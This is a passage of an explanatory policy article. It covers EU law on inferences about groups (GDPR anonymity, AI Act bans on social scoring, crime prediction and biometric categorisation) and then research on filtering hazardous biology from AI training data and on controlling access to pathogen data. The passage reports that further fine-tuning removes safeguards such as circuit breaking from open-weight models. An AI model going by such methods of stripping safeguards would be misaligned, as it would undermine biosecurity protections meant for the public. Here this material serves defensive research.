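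The board proposes that a release is anonymous if it passes three tests: no record stands out as unique, nobody could link a record to other data about the same person, and the release supports no inference about a particular person. The third test matters most for groups, because an inference counts against the release only if it draws on the person's own data and not on general knowledge or a pattern in the population. To check this, the data holder can produce the release with and without the person's record and compare what a reader could infer from each version. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, although the board does not set a limit on ε.

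The board illustrates the test with a bank whose anonymised loan history shows that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant, who was never in the data, and concludes she is a high risk. The loan history can still be anonymous. By the same reasoning, the invented block table used to predict a voter's race would probably pass too, since her own record hardly affects the estimate.

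An AI model must meet the same standard to count as anonymous. It fails if a user can prompt it to reveal something about a person that it learned from that person's data. A drug-dosing model trained with a small ε for each patient would have a good chance of passing. VaultGemma's guarantee is weaker evidence of anonymity because it covers stretches of text instead of people. The owner of an anonymous model can sell it or give it away without complying with the GDPR, even if the model is very good at predicting who will fall ill or miss a payment.

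### When the GDPR applies again

The bank's prediction about its new applicant is personal data, even if the loan history used to make it is not. In the board's example, "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, but the inference "Connor likes green" is information about Connor. The bank therefore needs a legal basis for scoring the applicant, and she can ask to see the score.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the scores that the German credit agency SCHUFA sells to lenders. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) summarise the case. The agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others did. The court ruled that this group inference is *profiling* under the GDPR, and that a score can itself count as an automated decision even if a different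 company acts on it. People generally have a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

The GDPR forbids processing sensitive data, including data about health, ethnicity and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. A European landlord who used surnames and addresses to predict applicants' ethnicity would therefore also be processing sensitive data.

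These rules help only if someone is the subject of a prediction and finds out about it. The bank could use its anonymous loan history to close branches in a district or stop advertising there. Everyone in the district would find it harder to borrow, but the bank would not have processed data about any of them.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act originally listed eight prohibited practices, according to INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*. The bans on social scoring, crime prediction and biometric categorisation directly restrict group inference. They apply to companies that sell such systems and those that use them. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

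| Practice | Prohibited | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges a driver proportionately more for recorded speeding |
| Crime prediction | Police predict terrorism solely from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Software helps police assess two robbery suspects who discussed buying weapons online |
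| Biometric categorisation | A system infers people's religion from their faces or tattoos | A hospital sorts images of patients by skin colour to help diagnose cancer |

The guidelines are not binding. As the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Social scoring

The first ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify "natural persons or groups of persons over a certain period of time". The system must use their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics, and the resulting score must lead to worse treatment. The treatment must also meet at least one of two conditions:

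- It takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- It is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

This wording covers more than most privacy rules because it mentions groups. The Commission adds that a score for a whole school may fall under the ban if it combines evaluations of the students' behaviour and directly affects them. The ban can also protect groups that discrimination law does not cover, such as people who pay their bills late or have no internet connection.

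In one of the Commission's examples, which closely follows a scandal in the Netherlands, a tax authority scores parents for childcare benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality. Many families lose their benefits, must repay what they received and fall deep into debt. The ban applies to such a system even if no family's record leaks.

Accurate and relevant patterns are harder to challenge. Smoking is clearly relevant to cancer risk, so the ban would probably not stop an insurer from charging Mary more in proportion to that risk. It is less clear whether the ban would stop a lender from turning away a whole district. The Commission counts an address as a personal characteristic and says that a credit agency may not judge applicants for a housing loan by unrelated characteristics. But the lender could argue that late payments in the district make the address relevant.

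EU consumer credit law gives the applicant a firmer argument, because it requires lenders to assess people on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and forbids them to use sensitive data or information from social networks. A rule that lists permitted data leaves less room for dispute about what counts as "unrelated", but each industry needs its own.

### Crime prediction

The second ban covers AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. The idea is that the police should judge people on what they have done. A profile may describe a category of offenders, but the Commission says that applying it to a specific person counts as profiling that person.

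The word "solely" limits the ban. The ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Other information may also take a system outside the ban if it makes a real difference to the result. Without this condition, a police force could claim an exception by adding one trivial fact to a profile. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, adds that human review must contribute to the decision and not merely approve the software's recommendation.

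The ban does not cover predictions of minor administrative offences or of crimes by companies. It usually does not apply to a private business protecting its own interests, such as a bank looking for financial irregularities. The AI Act does not apply at all to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption could cover an army that used AI to plan a removal like that of 1942.

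A prediction that falls outside the ban can still be illegal under other laws. Dutch probation officers used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. According to FPF, an investigation found that the tool misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and could discriminate. The justice ministry told the probation service to adjust it or stop using it.

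### Software that scores neighbourhoods

*Area-based predictive policing* estimates where crime is likely instead of who will commit it. The software uses past crime rates and street maps to show the police where to send patrols. The Commission places it outside the ban because, in principle, it does not assess specific individuals.

Residents may notice little difference. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B have the same population, and each has 2,000 drug offences a year. The police have always sent 60 percent of their patrols to A, so they record 600 offences there and 400 in B. The software therefore gives A a higher score, although the true rates are equal. If the police then divide patrols in proportion to recorded offences, A will keep getting 60 percent of them, and the new records will seem to confirm the score.

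If patrols stop innocent people at the same rate wherever they go, someone in A is one and a half times as likely to be stopped as someone in B. If most of A's residents belong to a minority, that minority receives most of the extra attention, even though the software never used anyone's name or ethnicity. Differential privacy would not help, because noise at ε = 0.5 for each offence would typically change the two counts by only about 3.

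The Commission draws the line at the point where the software combines a neighbourhood's score with information about a person. Consider a man who lives in A:

1. The software sends more patrols to A, and an officer stops him there. The ban does not apply, because the software has not assessed him.
2. The software rates him as a likely offender because of his address and other characteristics. This is profiling, and the ban applies if the rating rests on nothing else.
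3. The police already have evidence that he was buying weapons, and the software adds information about the area. The ban does not apply.

The first case can harm far more people than the second, and an officer who has seen the map may suspect the man for the same reason the software would. The Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, which require safeguards such as human oversight, cover software that estimates a particular person's risk of offending, so they too may not apply to software that scores only streets.

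Banning every use of crime maps would probably hinder ordinary police work. Police have to decide where to patrol, and residents of a neighbourhood with many burglaries may want more officers. A narrower rule could require police to test whether the software reproduces the patrol pattern already in its data, for instance by comparing its scores with victim surveys, which do not depend on where officers go.

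### Biometric categorisation

The third ban covers systems that categorise individual people by biometric data, such as their face, voice or way of walking, to work out their race, their religion or philosophy, their politics, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. A camera system that flagged passers-by as Uyghur would fall under the ban. So would a social media company's system that inferred users' sexual orientation from their photographs to choose advertisements.

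The ban concerns biometric data, so it does not apply to a language model that infers someone's politics or religion from written comments. The Commission also excludes categorisation by clothes and accessories, such as headscarves or crosses. The dispute over whether face classifiers rely on bone structure or on grooming could therefore become legally important. A company might argue that its model detects hats and make-up, and that claim is hard to disprove when the model is a neural network trained on whole photographs.

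The prohibition does not cover systems that sort people by skin or eye colour, even though skin colour can be a close substitute for race. It also does not cover systems that categorise a whole group without examining the individuals in it. The second exception should not apply to a camera that reports how many Uyghurs enter a neighbourhood, because the camera has to classify each face before counting. The Commission lists this kind of demographic counting as individual categorisation.

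Some exceptions protect the same groups as the ban. Developers may label lawfully acquired images by ethnicity to check that their training data represent everyone. Without such labels, they might not notice that a face recognition system was trained on too few darker-skinned faces. The police may also label and filter images, for example to identify victims of child abuse. Systems that infer sensitive traits from biometric data but are not banned count as high-risk.

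### Changes and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and became enforceable on August 2. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). About a year after the bans took effect, FPF reported in another post in its series that no regulator had announced any action under them. The limits described above therefore came mostly from the Commission's reading of the law rather than decided cases.

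In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and these amendments have since come into force.

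The amendments to the AI Act add a ban on tools that create fake nude images of people and on using AI to make child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), they also postpone some obligations but keep the law's main provisions. Delays to the high-risk rules matter for group inference because the Act relies on those rules to control many systems that fall just outside Article 5. None of these main changes concerns software that scores neighbourhoods.

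A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. A 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would let organisations reuse personal data for research or statistics without checking whether the new purpose is compatible with the original. That would make it easier to discover both useful and harmful patterns about groups. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry considers the EU's reforms too slow, while digital-rights groups think they go too far.

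### Group privacy, predictive privacy and reasonable inferences

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to justify stronger protection. In their 2017 book *Group Privacy*, Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot ask whether a group can have a privacy interest of its own. The modest version of the claim is that members share an interest in what others infer about their group. The stronger version is that the group itself holds a right that is more than the sum of its members' rights. Floridi defends the stronger version by comparing people to fish in a shoal. Fishermen try to catch the shoal rather than any particular fish, so protecting each fish separately does not address the danger.

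Floridi also argues that analysts create groups for a purpose instead of finding them in nature. For example, a lender may group people who shop late at night and have recently moved house. These people did not choose to form a group, but they can all lose access to loans because the lender put them in one.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff says that someone violates the *predictive privacy* of a person or group by using data about many other people to predict sensitive information about them against their will or without their knowledge. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he argues that differential privacy helps legitimise such predictions. Companies promise users that nobody can recover their data from a model, so users share more of it, and the companies use it to build models that classify other people.

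Part of this charge is convincing. Differential privacy is supposed to make it safer for people to contribute their data, and a model trained on more people usually predicts more accurately, even for people whose data it never used. European law adds another incentive, because the European Data Protection Board says that quickly anonymising data and deleting the originals can help a company show that its interests justify using the data in the first place. Protecting the records can therefore make it legally easier to extract patterns from them.

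Mühlhoff goes further and suggests that industry promotes differential privacy in order to keep discriminatory businesses viable, but gives no direct evidence of that motive. The same technique lets hospitals study diseases and statistical agencies publish tables, and a company that stopped using it could still build the same model with less protection for its users. It would be better to criticize the claim that a model is harmless because its training was private.

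Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more practical rule in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Companies would have to justify an inference before using it if it could invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or if it is hard to verify and affects an important decision. They would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
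- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference. A lender that judged people by their late-night shopping might fail the first two requirements even if it showed that its model was accurate. An unfair use would remain unfair even if better data corrected an inaccurate prediction. The proposal does not settle who decides what is acceptable, and a person would still have to learn about an inference before challenging it.

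### Groups without members who know each other

If groups are given rights, someone has to exercise them. An Indigenous nation with its own government can give or refuse consent collectively, but late-night shoppers who recently moved house have no one to represent them. They do not know that they belong to the group, and the lender's model may sort people differently next month. Even members of a familiar group may disagree. Some smokers want to keep insurers from learning their cancer risk, while others, like Mary, want to know their own risk so that they can quit.

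The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have allowed groups to complain to a regulator. The final Act gives this right to any person or legal entity, which includes established organisations but not unorganised groups. The GDPR allows non-profit organisations to act for people, and EU countries can let them do so without a mandate from each person affected. A successful case could stop a practice for everyone, but compensation generally requires identifying the people to be paid.

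This objection is strong against a right that a group must exercise, but weaker against a ban on a use. Article 5 forbids certain scoring of groups whether or not their members know one another, and a regulator can enforce it without asking the members to appoint a representative. Enforcement depends on the regulator finding the system, which may be difficult if nobody knows to complain.

### Whether discrimination law is enough

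Critics of new privacy rights can also argue that discrimination law already deals with the worst harms. It sometimes protects whole neighbourhoods. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that placed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but at less than two metres elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered from the same measure. She did not have to show that the company knew or predicted anything about her.

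Discrimination law has two important gaps. It protects listed characteristics, such as sex, religion and ethnic origin, but not habits such as shopping late at night. The social scoring ban partly fills this gap. Discrimination law also covers only certain parts of life. The EU directive behind the Bulgarian case applies to jobs, education, housing and services, but largely not to police patrols. Residents of an over-policed neighbourhood could still turn to national constitutions and human rights law, but they would have to show that the patrols, rather than real differences in crime, caused the unequal treatment.

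### Medicine and social science

A broad right against prediction would cover many useful inferences. Suppose a hospital's software uses data from many other patients to predict that an unconscious patient is developing sepsis. Because the software infers sensitive health information without her knowledge, Mühlhoff's definition, read literally, would make this a violation of her privacy, although the prediction may save her life. A political scientist who estimates how members of a religious minority voted would also predict sensitive information about a group without its knowledge.

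The right to reasonable inferences handles these cases better, because a hospital can easily explain why blood pressure is an acceptable basis for predicting sepsis. The European Commission also says that Article 5's ban on social scoring does not cover combining relevant health data to diagnose patients, partly because this typically does not lead to unjustified treatment.

Rules about uses can stop someone from acting on an accurate finding without restricting research. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums on the basis of reliable statistics. Researchers can still study how sex affects accidents and life expectancy, but insurers cannot use it to set an individual's price. The ruling also hurt some of the people whom discrimination law protects. Young women lost the cheaper car insurance they had been offered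 because they have fewer serious accidents than young men.

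## Keeping hazardous biology out of training data

Courts can stop insurers from pricing by sex because insurers are known companies that want to keep operating legally. Someone who used biological knowledge to start an epidemic would already be breaking the law in most countries, and punishing them afterwards would not help the people infected. Some researchers therefore want to limit what AI models learn about dangerous biology. *Data filtering* removes documents on hazardous subjects before training, whoever wrote them. Another proposal, *Biosecurity Data Levels*, would restrict access to new data about dangerous viruses so that few developers could train on it.

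### A hazard without a personal record

A virus's genome is not a record about any person, and the people a more dangerous virus could harm may have no records in the training data to hide, correct or erase.

A developer could still apply differential privacy with each document as the unit of privacy, but hiding a whole subject would take an enormous amount of noise. One collection used in safety research contains 24,453 documents on *dual-use* biology, meaning biology that could help with both medicine and weapons. At ε = 2 for each document, the group-size bound gives the collection a combined ε of 48,906. Lowering the combined ε to 1 would require an ε of about 0.00004 for each document. The same guarantee would cover every other subject with as many documents or fewer, so the model would also learn hardly anything about many diseases and their treatments.

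Filtering can remove one subject and leave the others alone. A developer can also combine it with noise, as Google did for VaultGemma.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on language models that they trained from scratch. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their full filter had two stages:

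1. Search each document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from the 24,453 biology documents. Keep every document that contains fewer than two of them.
2. Give the remaining documents to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Remove those that score above a chosen threshold.

The list is fast but crude, because a news report about an epidemic uses many of the same words as a technical paper. The classifier is slower but considers the whole text. About 92 percent of documents passed the first stage, so the classifier examined only the rest. Running it took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the language model.

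Each language model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructive and specialised text. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final phase. A weaker filter added the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96 percent of documents there, so the classifier cleared about 47 percent of those the list had flagged.

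The strong filter therefore probably discarded a great deal of harmless science. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter that removes 8.42 percent of all documents removes about 840 for every hazardous one. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they note that losing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

### Scores on hazardous and ordinary subjects

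To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology related to biological threats. It is a *proxy benchmark*, so a high score does not show that a model could help anyone make a weapon. It is also easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50 percent, which is hardly better than always choosing the longest answer.

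They therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The filtered models scored lower on this version than the unfiltered model, but filtering reduced scores less than *circuit breaking*, a competing method that retrains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

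Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' scores on 53 subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so any differences between them were not simply due to the amount of training. But none of them was as capable as the best models of similar size, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

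### Resistance to further training

Filtering helps most after a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can then continue training the model. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text related to the benchmark, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models protected only by safeguards added after the original training.

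The researchers also continued training on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own use. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Circuit breaking seems to suppress knowledge that the model still has, so even unrelated training can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has much less to recover.

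The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06 percent of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much in absolute terms, but they expect that finding suitable text would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation. The WMDP project's benchmarks and document collections cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they were a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material. Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone gives them.

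The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding deliberately false biology documents to the final phase of training. This did not clearly help, and it often raised filtered models' benchmark scores. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

### Knowledge that a filter can remove

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on text with less harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model needs such knowledge to explain a laboratory technique but not to insult someone.

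If they are right, filtering would do little to stop a model from guessing people's ethnicity or home town from their posts. The necessary knowledge, such as which surnames are common in a community and which slang is used in a city, is spread across ordinary news, fiction and conversation. Removing all of it would make the model much less useful. Filtering works better for hazardous biology because the most technical knowledge appears in fewer places.

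### Results from 2026

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering worked better on larger models, in tests on language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A filter that works on a small model might instead have failed on a large one, which can learn more from the few relevant passages that slip through. The models tested were too small to learn enough about weapons to show whether a filter works, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine and keep the rest of biology.

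Researchers compared removing whole documents from training data with removing individual tokens. Suppose a history of a city includes one paragraph on how its hospital treated cholera. A document filter has to keep or discard the entire history, whereas a token filter can remove just the medical words. In the experiments, token filtering removed as much of the models' medical ability as document filtering did, with less damage to their ability in biology.

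Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computation the filtered model had used with token filtering, and about one-thirtieth with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

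Another worry was that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they adjusted the weights in the opposite direction from normal to make medical text harder for the model to predict. Further training could still teach the model medicine, but at 1 billion parameters, it needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

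These results are encouraging, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on the largest commercial models, which are far bigger. Medicine is also a broad subject that is fairly easy to recognise, whereas a filter for weapons-related biology would have to separate papers that share most of their vocabulary and methods. Some papers are useful for both vaccines and weapons.

### What AI companies disclose

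Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues found similar public statements in 2025, including one from Anthropic. None of the companies explained precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had tested the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company's filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or removes only the most obvious material.

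Filtering training data matters most for models with public weights, because their developers cannot rely on output classifiers or monitor how people use the models. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights. A regulator that accepted this argument would need to see the share of data removed and the results of independent tests.

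### Leaving viruses out of ESM3 and Evo 2

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3 is trained on proteins and can design new ones. Evo 2 is trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. These models can help researchers understand diseases and develop drugs, but similar abilities might help someone make a virus more dangerous.

ESM3's developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins when training the public version, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the developers of the Evo models, told The New York Times (2026).

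ESM3 and Evo 2 both did worse on tasks involving viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the data levels, cites these results as its main evidence that a biological model's abilities depend on the particular data it was trained on. The evidence is stronger for ESM3, because nobody has shown how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing viruses in its training data.

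In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing kind of comparison by training versions of ESM-2, an older type of protein model, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test scored how well each model ranked mutations by their laboratory-measured effects, with 1 being a perfect match.

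| Proteins tested | Gain from the smallest to the largest model, unfiltered | Same gain, with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Without viral data, the larger models gained only 36 percent as much on viral proteins as they did with it, but almost exactly as much on everything else. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for several others the researchers found little or no clear effect. An average score can therefore overstate how well a filter protects against a particular virus.

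A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, filtering out only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11 percent of the training data. Filtering out all viral proteins and close relatives removed 4.8 percent, over 40 times as much, but made the models only about 1.6 times worse at predicting viral proteins than the narrow filter did. Later training can restore almost all of the ability these models lose through filtering. Maiwald and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to models or data.

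### The five data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to biological data before it reaches model developers. Their proposal, published in February 2026, sorts data into Biosecurity Data Levels by how much it would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The name resembles the safety levels of biological laboratories, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated. A shorter article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), appeared the same month as the proposal.

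| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause epidemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use, in a controlled environment |
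| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance and the strictest controlled environment |

The rules would apply only to newly created data. At the lower levels, researchers could still download what they needed, but the provider would record who took it and watch for unusual activity, such as a surge in downloads. It could also plant decoy records that no legitimate project should need, and opening one would trigger an alert.

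For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose *trusted research environments*, which are secure computer systems where scientists can analyse data without taking it away. Medical researchers already use them. OpenSAFELY, for example, is a platform for research on patient records in England. A typical project works like this:

1. The operator checks who the researchers are and approves a specific project.
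2. The researchers send their code to the data, and it runs on isolated computers.
3. Staff check the results and release only those that meet the rules.

### What health-data privacy can and cannot offer

Besides these secure systems, Bloomfield and colleagues borrow the idea of controlling data at its source from health-data privacy. Privacy rules often do this, whereas most work on AI safety concerns training, the security of model weights or what a model is allowed to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues also borrow the rule that researchers should receive only the data their project needs.

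Combining many patients' records usually makes a result safer to publish. A table showing that a drug works better in older patients reveals almost nothing about any one of them, so staff can release it. With viruses, however, the general pattern may be the dangerous part. A model trained on thousands of virus samples could pass every test of individual privacy and still help its user predict which changes would make a virus spread more easily. Staff would therefore have to judge what someone could do with a result before releasing it.

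For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking away the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. They also want to prevent such models from reproducing their training data, and they cite the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD on this point. Differential privacy could help with that narrower task, but it would not make the weights safe to release, because they would still encode the general patterns in the data.

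Other rules borrowed from health privacy may also work less well. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to store summaries instead of raw sequences where feasible, as health researchers do to protect patients. But a summary detailed enough for useful research may keep the pattern a model needs. Consent does not carry over either, because a patient who agrees to share her own records accepts a risk only for herself, and nobody can accept one on behalf of everyone an epidemic might reach.

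Existing research environments have mostly supported statistical work. Training a large model inside one would require many specialised chips and much tighter security. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the expense and want the US Congress to fund a shared system, so that small laboratories could comply.

### Managed access to biological models

A developer can also restrict access to the finished model. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes checking users of riskier tools more strictly, without shutting out legitimate scientists who lack money or connections. The report was published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It describes four levels of risk, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic. Anyone could use the safest tools, while users of the riskiest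 would have to document their project and have an institution oversee it.

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, users send requests and receive answers without holding the weights, so the developer can monitor users and withdraw their access. Hosted access can also help scientists who do not have the computers to run a large model.

Managed access could reduce the harm that filtering does to legitimate research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its general model and then, for trusted users only, connect it to a restricted library of dual-use science. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for approved scientists.

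Some companies have begun to give selected users special access. The main biological example in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) is OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which offers advanced tools to trusted developers and government partners working on biodefence and public health. Trump and colleagues warn that such schemes could favour institutions that already have prestige and government contracts. They want access for diagnostic laboratories, public-health agencies and scientists in regions where outbreaks are likely to do the most harm.

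University researchers have little reason to run such a system. The Virginia academic points out that promotion committees reward publications and freely available software, and that it took years to persuade them to value the software. Few committees would give the same credit for a restricted model, which the laboratory would also have to run and supervise for years.

### Delays during an outbreak

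Controls on viral data could slow the response to an epidemic, so Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same Virginia academic supports the general approach but doubts that this exception would work quickly enough.

Scientists openly shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the disease would become.

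Experience with health data makes this a realistic concern. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Even a two-month wait would have taken up almost all the time between the first genome and the declaration of a pandemic. To prevent such delays, Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

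Even with deadlines, ordinary requests would probably take too long in an emergency. Governments could instead write a rule that automatically lifts the restrictions when, for example, a health agency reports an unexplained cluster of severe illness. False alarms would sometimes trigger the rule, and no release could be completely reversed because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

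### Data that is already public

Maiwald and colleagues say that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public. One developer can leave it out of training, but others can still use it. The data levels would not change this, because they cover only new data.

The value of these controls therefore depends on how much more dangerous future data will be than what anyone can download today. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the most informative data comes from laboratory experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. These experiments take money and expertise, while computing power and AI software are becoming easier to obtain. If they are right, controlling data from new experiments could slow the spread of dangerous abilities even though it cannot undo past publications. Waiting would make the controls less useful because more of this data would become public.

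The levels might also make it safer to release some models openly. If outsiders could not obtain the data needed to add a dangerous ability, a developer would have less reason to keep the weights private. This works only if the ability cannot be added without that data.

### Uncertain links between data and capability

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities closely match the information in its training data, but they admit this may be wrong. Several models already use genetic sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive, without the experimental data that the higher levels would protect. They say the framework will need revision if large amounts of ordinary data turn out to be enough. Trump and colleagues also raise the possibility that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms could contribute to advanced abilities.

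The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for the assumption, since data on one family of viruses did not readily make up for missing data on another. When they removed only some families from the training data, their models mostly got worse at those families and kept their ability with others. This helps the case for narrow controls, because researchers studying unrestricted viruses would lose little.

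But the study covers one type of model, with at most 3 billion parameters. Its tests measure how well a model predicts facts about proteins. A lower score shows that filtering removed some of that ability, but nobody has established how such scores relate to the risk of an epidemic. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) forecasts that biological AI tools will continue to depend on large datasets. That makes data a plausible point of control, but it does not show which data matters most.

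Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to test this systematically by training models with and without particular datasets. Until more such results exist, keeping the highest levels narrow seems sensible, because restricting data that adds nothing to dangerous abilities would burden science without protecting anyone.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

Filtering and the data levels both require someone to decide which topics are dangerous, whereas differential privacy treats every record alike. At present, developers mostly make that decision themselves. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's lead authors, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists and that some developers are left "to make their best guess".

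Developers' guesses about the risk differ. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 excluded large groups of viruses. The team that built *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, included them and judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That judgement may well be reasonable, but the team also wanted to build the model. Protein designers have not agreed on an approach either. In a response to the US government, Rosetta Commons (2025), a protein design research community, said it did not expect a consensus on how best to reduce the risks.

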